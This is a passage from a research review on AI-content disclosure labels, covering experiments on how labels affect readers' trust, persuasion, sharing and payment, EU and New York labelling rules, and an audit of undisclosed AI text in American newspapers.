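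People who notice a label may rely on it even when it is wrong. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), participants looked at faces labeled as human or AI-generated. When a label was wrong, their responses matched the label more closely than the face's real origin. They could not reliably tell the difference from the faces themselves, so they had little besides the label to judge by, which is usually true of newspaper readers as well.

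### What people think the words mean

Most people have a reasonable idea of what "AI-generated" means. Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* summarises a study of labels by David Rand of MIT and three colleagues, covering the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. People associated "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They associated "deepfake" and plain "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it.

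Readers struggle to tell from a byline how much AI contributed to a story. The University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved* describes an experiment in which people read the same story about the safety of the sweetener aspartame under one of five bylines. They were unsure what AI had contributed. *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) reports that readers gave varied and often inaccurate explanations of bylines crediting AI. Most assumed a person was also involved and came up with their own accounts of how the person and the AI might have shared the work.

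By contrast, people assume that headlines labelled "AI-generated" were entirely AI's work, according to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated*. The format may explain the difference, because a byline normally names an author and a bare label does not. Readers may therefore imagine a person at work even when a byline mentions AI. "AI-assisted" implies that a person was involved, but it is as vague as the notes in The Plain Dealer.

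A single label can be a poor fit for small edits. In 2024, Meta was putting "Made with AI" on photographs, including some whose owners had only used an AI tool to extend the background. The owners objected and Meta revised the label, as Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* recounts.

People who expect viewers to misread a label have a reason not to use one. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes interviews with two creators, one of whom made financial posts for Instagram and had used AI to adapt magazine images to the page layout. The creator had not disclosed this, and worried that viewers who saw an AI label would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past.

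### Four ways to show who did what

A more detailed label might prevent such misunderstandings. For *More Human or More AI?*, ten designers sketched ways to show how a journalist and an AI model had divided the work on an article. They produced 69 ideas, which the researchers used to build four working versions.

The plainest disclosure design was a short paragraph describing what the model and the journalist had each done. A "role-based" timeline used icons of a person and a robot to show who had worked on the article and in what order. A "task-based" timeline showed five stages of producing an article, marked AI's involvement with a sparkle symbol, and showed more detail when the reader hovered over a stage. The last design was a chatbot with a menu of preset questions.

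Thirty-two people aged 22 to 72 tried all four designs on two BBC articles, each in two versions. In the mostly human version, ChatGPT wrote the headline and made small style changes. In the mostly AI version, it wrote the whole text from the headline alone.

Participants could usually tell the two versions apart with any of the designs, but the timelines distorted some people's impressions. The role-based timeline made AI's share of the mostly human articles look too large. The odds that a participant would credit AI with a larger share were roughly 3.5 to 5 times as high with this timeline as with the other designs. One participant complained that it "gives you the idea that the roles are done half half", perhaps because it shows a robot icon however little AI contributed.

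The task-based timeline had the opposite effect on the mostly AI articles, which looked more human than they did with the paragraph or the chatbot. This result is less certain, because the range of plausible values includes no difference.

Participants nevertheless rated the role-based timeline clearer than the paragraph and the chatbot, and most often ranked the task-based one first. Asking readers whether a label is clear is therefore a poor test of whether it informs them accurately. Participants liked the paragraph least, and one said it looked "like a legal disclaimer". The chatbot gave the most detail but was the hardest to understand. Nine participants never discovered that the task-based timeline had hidden details.

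None of this shows whether people would notice the designs on a real news site. Each participant read an article, saw the disclosure appear beneath it and answered questions about it, sixteen times in a row.

### Descriptions and warnings

*Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a policy paper, distinguishes two goals for labels. A process label shows how content was made, while a warning label is meant to keep the content from misleading people. A process label does not show whether the content is true, since both AI and people can write accurate or false articles. But people often treat the label as if it did.

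In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Some people saw no label, and others saw a process label, a warning or a combination of the two. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, including one that mentioned only that AI had generated the image.

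In the second of the two experiments, people who saw the "AI-generated" label found it more helpful for judging whether the post was true than other people found an explicit warning that the image "could mislead". The first group had treated a description of how the image was made as a warning. Their suspicion was justified because every image was misleading, but this meant the experiments could not show whether people would also doubt something true.

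Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this question on 1,354 people, who each judged 24 posts pairing true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images. One true post, for example, used an AI-generated picture to announce that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of the television series *Wednesday*.

When AI-generated images had labels, people were less likely to believe the false claims that accompanied them, but also more hesitant about the true ones. They also became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, which had no label. They seem to have taken the missing label as a sign that the claim was true, although the instructions had explained that the labels described how the images were made.

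The instructions may have exaggerated this mistake, because they also described the task as identifying false claims, which could have encouraged people to treat any label as a clue. The size of the effect may also be different for articles, because a fabricated photograph is false evidence that something happened, whereas a machine-written sentence can report the same facts as a human one. But readers of an AI notice could easily draw the same wrong conclusion.

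### The European and New York labels

The EU's AI Act requires labels to be "clear and distinguishable". The advertising experiments offer some guidance on how to meet that requirement, since both plain wording and a conspicuous box helped readers. They also suggest that a label can seem clear to a regulator but fail to inform most readers. A regulator would learn more by asking a sample of readers how they thought the article had been written than by checking the type size.

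The wording of the EU's free icons fits the evidence fairly well. The Act refers to content that is "generated or manipulated", but the icons use "modified" instead of "manipulated", which people associate with deceit.

New York's bill would put its notice at the top of the page, as the European Commission suggests, but readers noticed labels least in that position in Wojdynski and Evans's eye-tracking experiment. More readers in the laboratory noticed a label at the foot, though anyone who stopped reading early would miss it. The experiment is about a decade old and tested advertising labels, so the percentages may not hold for AI notices on a phone. A publisher could make readers less likely to miss the notice by repeating it halfway through the article, which would probably satisfy both laws.

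The sentence New York would require is much more explicit than "brand voice", but readers can't tell from it whether anyone checked the article. If they take it as a warning, they will doubt a carefully checked budget report as much as one that nobody read before publication.

In the EU, the same misreading would do less harm. A compulsory label there usually means that nobody has done the human review that would have exempted the text. The wording "Not reviewed by an editor" would make this clear to readers. The greater danger is that readers will trust an article because it has no label, even though the Act does not require anyone to check text that a person wrote.

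## Whether labels change trust

In most experiments, people trust or value a text less when it has an AI label than when the same text has none. The drop is usually small, and it depends on the kind of text and on what people think the AI did.

### Headlines

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with almost 5,000 people in total. In the first, about 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, without the name of a news outlet. Half were true and half were false. ChatGPT had written half of each kind from the full articles, and the others kept their original wording. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy on a six-point scale, and the rest rated how willing they were to share them.

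Labels on the AI-written headlines lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points. The word "false" lowered the ratings of false headlines by 0.58 points, so participants did not treat "AI-generated" as equivalent to "false". Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so the label cancelled most of that advantage.

AI labels lowered participants' ratings of true and false headlines by about the same amount, so the labels did not help people tell them apart. Altay and Gilardi also put AI labels on some headlines that people had written, and participants rated those lower as well. Seeing labels did not change how much participants trusted news or journalists in general.

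Altay and Gilardi mention a 2014 Dutch experiment in which journalists gave higher ratings to articles labelled as human-written, while other readers tended to prefer those labelled as computer-written.

### Full articles

People have more to judge by when they read a whole article. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon showed each of 1,483 Americans one AI-written article about the film Barbie, a BRICS summit or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The articles appeared to come from an invented outlet called "Intelligent Press". Some versions were labelled as AI-generated, and some ended with links to the news reports the AI had used.

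The AI label lowered trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. It did not detectably change how accurate or fair people thought the article was. When the article listed its sources, most of the drop in trust disappeared.

In Toff and Simon's experiment, the label reduced trust most among people who already trusted the news most. The drop also appeared mainly among those who knew most about how journalists work. The label made no difference to the most distrustful readers, although Toff and Simon had expected people who distrust the news to welcome a machine in place of journalists. The outlet was invented and had no reputation, so people might react less strongly to a label in a newspaper they have read for years. The word "Intelligent" in the outlet's name may also have made some participants think of AI before they saw any label.

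Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes a test in which ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland added AI notices to their articles and invited readers to answer a survey. Of those who responded, 42% said the notice made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely. These figures are a poor guide to readers in general, because people with strong feelings about AI were probably the most willing to respond. The survey also relied on readers' own judgment of how the notice affected their trust, and had no comparison group that saw the same story without a notice.

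Trusting News and Toff also ran two controlled experiments. In the first, 3,995 people read a story from an invented outlet. Notices about using AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents lowered trust by a small but statistically significant amount. A notice that AI had written the first draft had no significant effect. This is odd, because drafting is a much larger role than transcription. The three effects may have been too small and too similar for the experiment to rank them.

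The second experiment showed 2,008 people real stories from USA Today and Swiss Info, along with the outlet's name. Notices about AI summaries had no significant effect on trust, and notices about AI translation had almost none. This may be because the outlets were familiar and the uses of AI were harmless, but it may also be because the notices were easy to miss. One version appeared only when readers moved the cursor over an icon, and just 26% of the people given that version with a translated story noticed it.

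### Short and detailed notices

Publishers also have to decide how much these notices should explain. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, 34 people, apparently from the same group as in Prajod and colleagues' eye-tracking study, read news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without a notice, then eight more with either one-line or paragraph-long notices.

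After each article, participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was, which gave a trust score between 3 and 15. They could also spend a token to see the original source. The researchers falsely told them that tokens were limited. After every four articles, participants decided whether they would subscribe to the invented outlet.

| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
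| Average trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Share of articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Share of decisions in favour of subscribing | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Many of these differences could be due to chance. The detailed notice reliably lowered trust only in lifestyle articles. It reliably lowered subscriptions only when it described heavy use of AI, in which case 4 of 18 people subscribed.

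The increase in source-checking is hard to interpret. The researchers had intended it as a sign of distrust, but in interviews 22 people said they had spent tokens out of interest in the topic, while 19 mentioned trust. Trust mattered more for subscriptions, and 20 people cited a lack of trust as a reason for declining.

The articles without notices always came first, so practice or tiredness could have caused some of the later changes. The comparison between short and detailed notices avoids this problem, but it depends on groups of only 16 and 18 people and cannot show which part of the detailed notice put readers off.

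Trusting News found the opposite in its first experiment, which was much larger than the 34-person laboratory study and is better evidence. Among people who saw an AI notice, confidence in the outlet rose as the notice explained more about how and why the newsroom had used AI and whether a person had reviewed the result. This suggests that explanation helps, but confidence was highest among people who saw no notice or one saying that the newsroom had not used AI.

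### People who disclose their own use of AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied trust in the person or company that discloses AI use. The university's article *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes their 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

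By the same calculation, trust fell by about 7% in Toff and Simon's experiment. The comparison is rough because the studies used different measures, but people may plausibly be harder on a professional they depend on than on an unfamiliar news outlet. None of the examples in the university's article involves journalism, but a reader's relationship with a columnist like Casdorff may be more like a client's relationship with a designer than like glancing at an anonymous headline.

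Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a person had reviewed its output. Participants who often used AI also reacted negatively. According to LeeYouk, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a legal duty to label would not necessarily protect those who obey it from this loss of trust.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. Schilke called exposure by a third party "the worst possible outcome" for trust. Staying silent could still lose a writer less trust on average, because some undisclosed use is never discovered. If exposure reduced trust exactly twice as much as disclosure, a writer with less than an even chance of discovery would expect to lose less trust by saying nothing. The university's article does not give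 the size of the difference.

### Fiction

Readers of fiction have less reason to worry about false facts, but AI labels can still affect their opinion of a story. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a typical test of this. Participants read a sample written by ChatGPT, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to "an author". They then rated its quality, its creativity and how much they enjoyed it.

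*The authenticity penalty* summarizes 16 experiments on creative writing that researchers at three American business schools ran with 27,491 participants. AI labels lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings normally vary between people. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the experiments, and the researchers' attempts to reduce it failed.

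*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for naming an AI as the author. Each participant saw one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's model Claude. Some saw Claude's name above the story, others saw "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", and a third group saw no author. Average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were 4.52 with Claude's name, 4.72 with Taylor's and 4.37 without a name.

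This result does not contradict the larger project. With 254 participants in the analysis, Todasco and Cesare could have detected a medium-sized effect but would easily have missed a small one. Readers also differed in a way that the averages do not show. People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had Claude's name on it, while people who liked AI showed little or no such reluctance.

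### Why trust falls

Readers may trust labelled text less because they assume no person was involved. Altay and Gilardi tested this explanation in their second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. They told some participants that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its style. They told others it meant AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. In both groups, the label had no detectable effect.

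The penalty returned when Altay and Gilardi told participants that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. It was about the same size as in a group that received no explanation, so people seem to assume full automation unless told otherwise. This is unusually good evidence that the belief causes the penalty, because the researchers changed what people believed and the penalty changed with it. It does not show whether the AI's choice of topic or its writing mattered more.

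In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people lost trust even when they knew that AI had only proofread the work, so the assumption that AI did everything cannot be the whole explanation. People may want to know that someone checked a headline, but expect a professional to do the job personally.

Readers may also expect AI to make mistakes. This fits the lower accuracy ratings for headlines, but not Toff and Simon's finding that trust in the outlet fell while ratings of the article's accuracy did not. Their readers might still have expected errors in the outlet's other articles, and the links to sources could have eased that concern, so the experiment does not rule out fear of errors.

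Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a breach of norms. People expect human work, and someone who hands it to a machine seems to break an unwritten rule. In their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, people wrote about concerns including whether AI use was normal, whether the person was committed to the job, and whether the work was authentic. In a further experiment, disclosure lowered people's ratings on all three, and the lower ratings statistically accounted for the loss of trust. This evidence is less conclusive than an experiment that changed people's beliefs directly, because a general dislike of anyone who uses AI could lower all the ratings together.

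Perceived laziness alone seems a poor explanation, at least for short fiction. Todasco and Cesare's participants estimated that the story had taken about 148 minutes to write when it had a human author's name and 6 minutes when it had Claude's. Participants who imagined more effort tended to enjoy the story more, but average enjoyment did not differ reliably between the two bylines.

### Effects on unlabelled text

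Labelling some texts might make unlabelled ones seem more trustworthy. When fact-checkers put warnings on some false headlines, people found false headlines without warnings more believable, which researchers call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy. AI labels on images had a similar effect in an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

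Altay and Gilardi tested whether labelling some headlines as AI-generated raises the ratings of unlabelled ones, and did not detect this effect in either of their experiments. In the second, unlabelled headlines gained 0.04 points when others had AI labels, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.11. The researchers had told participants that every AI headline would have a label, so a missing label was strong evidence of human authorship. It may have made little difference because participants already assumed that people wrote ordinary headlines. If readers stop assuming this as AI text becomes more common, a missing label could start to affect ratings more.

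Mixing human and AI text can also increase the penalty for labelled items. In an experiment with Airbnb host profiles, an AI label lowered trust only if participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Researchers call this the Replicant Effect. An earlier study of headlines, which Altay and Gilardi cite, found a penalty of 1.9 percentage points when people saw only one kind of label and 3.6 points when they saw both.

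*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) argues that Amazon's bookshop is this kind of mixture, because buyers can suspect any book and have no reliable way to check. A newspaper that labels a few of its articles also creates a mixture, and on this evidence the labelled articles may lose more trust than they would on a fully AI-generated website.

### The comparison with sponsorship labels

A sponsorship label can also damage trust in the outlet if readers understand it. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment with the Bank of America advertisement, the few people who recognised it as advertising thought less of the publisher. They might have been more critical readers to begin with, so the label did not necessarily lower their opinion.

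The loss of trust is easier to justify for sponsored content than for AI-written content. The bank had an interest in what the article said about banking by phone, so readers had a specific reason to suspect a slant. An AI label reveals no such interest, though it does give readers a reason to ask who checked the text, and the answer may reassure them.

### Surveys of demand for labels

Although labels tend to lower trust, large majorities say they want them. In Toff and Simon's study, 81% of people who had not seen an AI label thought news organisations should tell readers when they use AI, as did 84% of those who had seen one. Only 15% of the first group and 11% of the second said instead that they didn't need to know as long as the organisation stood behind its reporting. An earlier Trusting News survey found that 94% of people wanted journalists to be open about AI.

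Most participants in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* preferred the detailed notice to a short label, even though the detailed notice scored worst on trust and subscriptions. Most also wanted government rules on disclosure. *More Human or More AI?* cites a six-country survey in which most readers wanted disclosure of news produced mainly by AI with some human oversight. The EU's exemption for reviewed text would often leave those readers without a label.

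Readers can ask for a label and then trust the labelled text less without contradicting themselves, because those who prefer to avoid AI-written news need the label to do so. Toff and Simon cite a Swiss survey in which 29% of people were willing to read news produced entirely by AI, compared with 84% for news made without it. In the Trusting News survey, 30% of respondents thought newsrooms should never use AI.

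The figures probably exaggerate how much labels matter to people in everyday reading, because it is easy to tell a researcher that transparency is important, and few people would say they prefer not to know. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* still treats the demand for labels as a reason to disclose, and argues that hiding AI use could do more damage.

### Harm or useful information?

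A publisher that discloses AI use in an accurate article can see the resulting loss of trust as a punishment for honesty. Altay and Gilardi's results partly support this complaint, because their labels made people doubt true headlines as much as false ones. A label with that effect does not help readers tell which claims are true. Altay and Gilardi argue that it would be better to label false content as false, whoever wrote it, and that the benefits of labelling harmless AI content are debatable.

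But readers also use trust to decide which outlets to rely on when they cannot check a story themselves, and how a newsroom works is relevant to that decision. Toff and Simon's readers behaved quite sensibly. They became a little more cautious about an unknown outlet, and a list of sources largely reassured them. The loss of trust was concentrated among people who knew how journalists work, which also counts against simple prejudice as the explanation.

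UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, in which researchers look back on their 2022 experiments with AI-written news, says the label shows readers that the work lacks "real human judgment". Lower trust is a reasonable response if that is true of the article, but not if people did the reporting and checked the AI's draft.

In most experiments, researchers give everyone the same text and change only the label. This isolates the label's effect, but it also makes any loss of trust look like a mistake, because the labelled version is never worse than the unlabelled one. Outside the laboratory, a label may be a useful clue if publishers check their AI-written articles less carefully than the rest. To find out whether readers' caution is justified, researchers would have to compare the error rates of labelled and unlabelled articles that newspapers have published.

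Lower trust does not always make a text less effective. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which most people believed the labels but found the messages just as persuasive.

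## Whether labels change what readers do

The political messaging experiment that Hedrih described is unusual because it measured whether people changed their minds. Most studies of labels ask people to rate a text, but people can rate a text poorly and still be persuaded by it, share it or pay for it.

### Persuasion

For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100. Each participant then read a message of about 100 words arguing for that position and rated their agreement again. The messages argued for paying college athletes and making social networks liable for harmful posts, and against geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and importing medicines. The researchers chose subjects on which few people had firm views so that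 the messages would persuade some readers, leaving an effect that a label could reduce.

OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote every message, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. Some participants read that the message came from an "expert AI model", others that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest learned nothing about the author. Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives the averages:

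| Measure | AI label | Human-expert label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who accepted the label | 94.6% | 89.3% | n/a |
| Rise in agreement (points) | 9.44 | 10.73 | 9.35 |
| Rating of the message's accuracy (0 to 100) | 63 | 65 | 64 |
| Willingness to share it (0 to 100) | 44 | 46 | 46 |

None of the differences in the last three rows was statistically significant. The comparison between the AI label and no label is the most useful one for a labelling law, because articles by people would normally have no label. The plausible range for that difference in persuasion runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 2.0, so the AI label might have removed almost a fifth of the message's effect, but it did not remove most of it.

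The comparison with the human expert is less clear. When the researchers excluded participants who had doubted their label, the AI label's disadvantage grew from 1.0 to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants also moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human expert label.

The figures for acceptance are on the high side, because they include people who said they had not questioned the authorship until they were asked, as well as people who agreed with the label. The label was also much harder to miss than a notice on a news site, because participants had to choose which supposed AI model or expert to read by picking a number from 1 to 10.

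### Why a believed label may not weaken an argument

The message about college athletes cited a study that valued an average college football player at $178,000 a year. Readers can find that figure persuasive without caring who or what wrote the sentence. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their messages stayed persuasive despite the label because they relied on evidence and credible sources. A personal essay about a parent's death would presumably lose much more of its effect if readers learned that a model had written it.

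The label may also have mostly confirmed what some people already suspected. Of the participants who saw no label, 31% thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure.

The word "expert" in the label could also have helped the message. New York's bill wouldn't require such a word, and the EU's icons don't include one, so a plain label might weaken a message more than this one did.

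Some studies have found that AI labels make messages less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named AI than when it named a person, especially an expert. That result is about how people judged the arguments, not whether they changed their minds about the policy.

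Health messages may be more sensitive to labels. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of medical research, reports that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. It also describes a study in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations weakened their belief in the theories, especially when they thought they were talking to a person. Gallegos and colleagues cite other conversation studies in which the label made no significant difference, so the question remains open.

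### Sharing and clicking

Most studies of sharing ask people what they would do. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* reports that Altay and Gilardi found AI labels made people less willing to share headlines, whether true or false. It also describes an experiment in which labels reduced willingness to share political news but not other news. A label that discourages people from sharing accurate reports has a drawback, even if it also slows the spread of false ones.

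Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on misleading AI-generated images and found smaller effects on sharing than on belief. The labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations and willingness to share by 0.11 to 0.15, but did not detectably change willingness to comment. These averages include labels with explicit warnings. LeeYouk notes that labels mentioning only the AI origin had little effect on what people said they would do with the posts.

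*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) recorded whether 997 participants clicked "read more". The effect of disclosure on clicking differed between politics, health and finance, and the published summary gives only preliminary results. Naming AI in the byline did not significantly change how credible people found the news, but revealing hidden AI use afterwards lowered its credibility.

Two other studies looked at engagement, such as liking, commenting and sharing. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that identical posts attracted less engagement when labelled "AI-generated". The drop was significantly smaller for posts labelled as enhanced with AI. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that adding detail to labels on AI-generated images did not change engagement among 105 participants.

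### Evidence from TikTok

The best data from outside the laboratory come from TikTok, which introduced a rule requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared audiences' reactions before and after the rule. The final analysis covered more than 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Disclosure reduced likes by 7–8% and overall engagement by about 7%.

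Creators may have changed what they posted when the rule arrived, so the TikTok data alone cannot isolate the effect of the label. But Carney and colleagues also ran eight experiments and found the same kind of drop in engagement. They attribute it to people feeling less connected to the creator, partly because people thought the creator had made less effort. Concerns about quality or a general dislike of AI did not explain it. Engagement fell less when the disclosure suggested that using the AI had taken work.

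Readers may feel a similar connection with a newspaper columnist, but few feel attached to whoever wrote an unsigned report on a city budget. The TikTok posts were also mostly videos and images, so the 7% figure is a poor forecast for newspaper articles.

Publishers have produced very little comparable evidence. The newsrooms that worked with Trusting News asked readers about trust but did not report whether their AI notices made people stop reading. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) measured reading and subscriptions at the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, but they studied how awareness of AI-generated misinformation affected demand for a trusted newspaper. They did not study the effect of labels on the newspaper's own articles.

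### Payment, reading time and subscriptions

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people would give up money or time for a story with an AI label. They had GPT-4 imitate the American author Jason Brown in a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants read a short biography of Brown. Half then learned that ChatGPT had written the story, and the rest were left to assume that Brown had.

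The researchers interrupted the story just as the professor began replying to a student who had used AI. Participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text for it. A computer drew an amount at random. Participants who had offered at least that much gave up the drawn amount and read the ending, and the others did not see it. Under these rules, people do best by stating what the ending is worth to them, because a lower offer can lose them the ending but cannot reduce the amount they would give up for it.

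Participants rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower when they thought ChatGPT had written it. They found it more predictable and less authentic, and were less likely to think it deserved publication in a leading literary journal. But both groups offered about 18 cents on average for the ending, with a difference of only 0.2 cents. The work time they offered differed by about two seconds, and those who thought ChatGPT had written the story spent only about 2% less time reading the first part. Neither difference was statistically significant.

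Thirty-seven percent of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Most of this group said human writing was more meaningful, and nearly two-thirds said they cared about writers' livelihoods. The AI label lowered their ratings by half a standard deviation and shortened their reading time somewhat, but it did not detectably change what they offered to pay.

This does not show that AI labels would leave book sales unchanged. Participants decided halfway through a story, when curiosity about the ending may have outweighed any objection to AI. Someone choosing a novel in a shop has no such curiosity yet and could easily pick another book. Participants also had only a few cents at stake, and nobody else could see their choice.

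Abel and Johnson noted in January 2025 that nobody had yet studied how AI labels affected book sales. Amazon's sales figures could not show this effect, because authors' declarations of AI use are private and buyers do not see them.

Experiments on news subscriptions have used free sign-ups. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a detailed notice about heavy AI use discouraged people from subscribing to an invented outlet, but the groups were very small. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article from the news site The Conversation, with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matching AI-generated image, then offered them the site's weekly newsletter. Between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group accepted, and neither the AI image nor its label made a significant difference.

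Participants who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Suspicion of AI might have put them off, but people who already disliked the site may also have been more likely to suspect it of using AI. The researchers randomly assigned the images and labels, not the beliefs, so they cannot fully separate these explanations.

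### The comparison with sponsored content

Research on sponsorship labels shows a similar gap between knowing where a text came from and acting on that knowledge. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 57 sets of data on articles, broadcasts, games and social media posts. It expressed each effect as a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that disclosure made no difference.

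Disclosure helped people recognise the material as advertising and understand that it was meant to persuade (a correlation of 0.26 for each). It also made them like the brand slightly less (−0.11). It had no statistically significant effect on whether they intended to do things such as buy the product or contact the advertiser (−0.02), and the results do not cover actual purchases.

Eisend and colleagues also examined why recognition has so little effect on attitudes. People who recognised content as advertising remembered the brand better but did not think less of it for that reason alone. Their opinion of the brand fell when they understood that somebody was trying to persuade them. Labels that mentioned this intention were better at making people understand it.

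This may help explain the results for AI labels, which do not identify anyone with a motive to mislead. Readers of Gallegos and colleagues' messages could accept that a model had written them and still see no reason to discount the evidence, whereas a label reading "Paid for by an association of college athletes" would have given them a reason.

Disclosures of sponsored content damaged credibility and attitudes to the brand much more when they came after the content than when they came earlier. If AI notices work the same way, a newspaper that puts its notice at the end of an article risks a worse reaction from the readers who get that far.

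### Habits formed over months

Many of these experiments last only a few minutes. Participants in Gallegos and colleagues' study read one message, and those in Abel and Johnson's read one story. AI wrote all of these texts for the experiments. Adena and colleagues used a real article, but each participant read it only once. Newspaper subscribers, by contrast, may see hundreds of notices a year from an outlet they already know.

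Repeated exposure could make labels matter less or more. Subscribers might stop noticing them. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 43 of 300 people could not correctly recall the author information for a very short story they had just read. Eisend and colleagues found that sponsorship disclosures harmed attitudes to brands less in more recent studies, perhaps because people had grown used to them. But a subscriber who is not bothered by one AI-written article might cancel after seeing fifty. Readers might also learn from experience whether a newspaper's labelled articles contain more mistakes.

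A newspaper could test whether labels change what readers do by showing AI notices to a random half of its subscribers for six months, then comparing how much each half read and how many cancelled. In the EU, it could lawfully do this with articles that qualify for the human-review exemption from disclosure.

### Preventing deception, warning of errors and protecting jobs

The behavioural evidence fits best with using labels to prevent deception. Labels serve that purpose if readers learn how a text was produced, even if they keep reading and accept its argument. Someone who learns that a model wrote a message and still agrees with it has made an informed choice.

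Labels look less useful as warnings of errors, because a warning should make people rely less on a doubtful text. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment could not settle this, because the researchers had corrected the messages, so participants who ignored the label were not misled. A better test would leave some errors in and measure whether the label made readers less likely to believe them.

The evidence that labels would serve the unions' aim of protecting human writers is weaker still. Abel and Johnson found no sign that readers would pay more for human work, even among people who said they would. The drop in engagement on TikTok is more encouraging for the unions, but it depended on people's attachment to individual creators. Labels could still protect some jobs if publishers avoided AI because they feared a bad reaction from readers, even if most readers would not have reacted that way.

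## How undisclosed AI text is found, and when publishers choose to disclose

A publisher that fears readers' reaction to a label can give up AI or use it without saying so. American newspapers usually seem to do the latter, although the evidence depends on software that estimates how a text was written.

### The audit of American newspapers

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Jenna Russell and colleagues ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram classed 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human-written and others machine-written. A mixed article could be a reporter's draft that a chatbot polished or an outline that it expanded, and Pangram cannot distinguish the two. The total of about 9% is therefore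 not the share of articles that would need a label under any particular law.

AI use varied widely by subject and owner. Pangram flagged 27.7% of weather articles but only 5.2% of those on crime and justice. It flagged 18.3% of articles at the newspaper chain Boone Newsmedia, but less than 2% at several other chains. It also flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, compared with 8% of those in English. Machine translation might account for some of that difference, but in a small check Pangram still classified human writing as human after machine translation.

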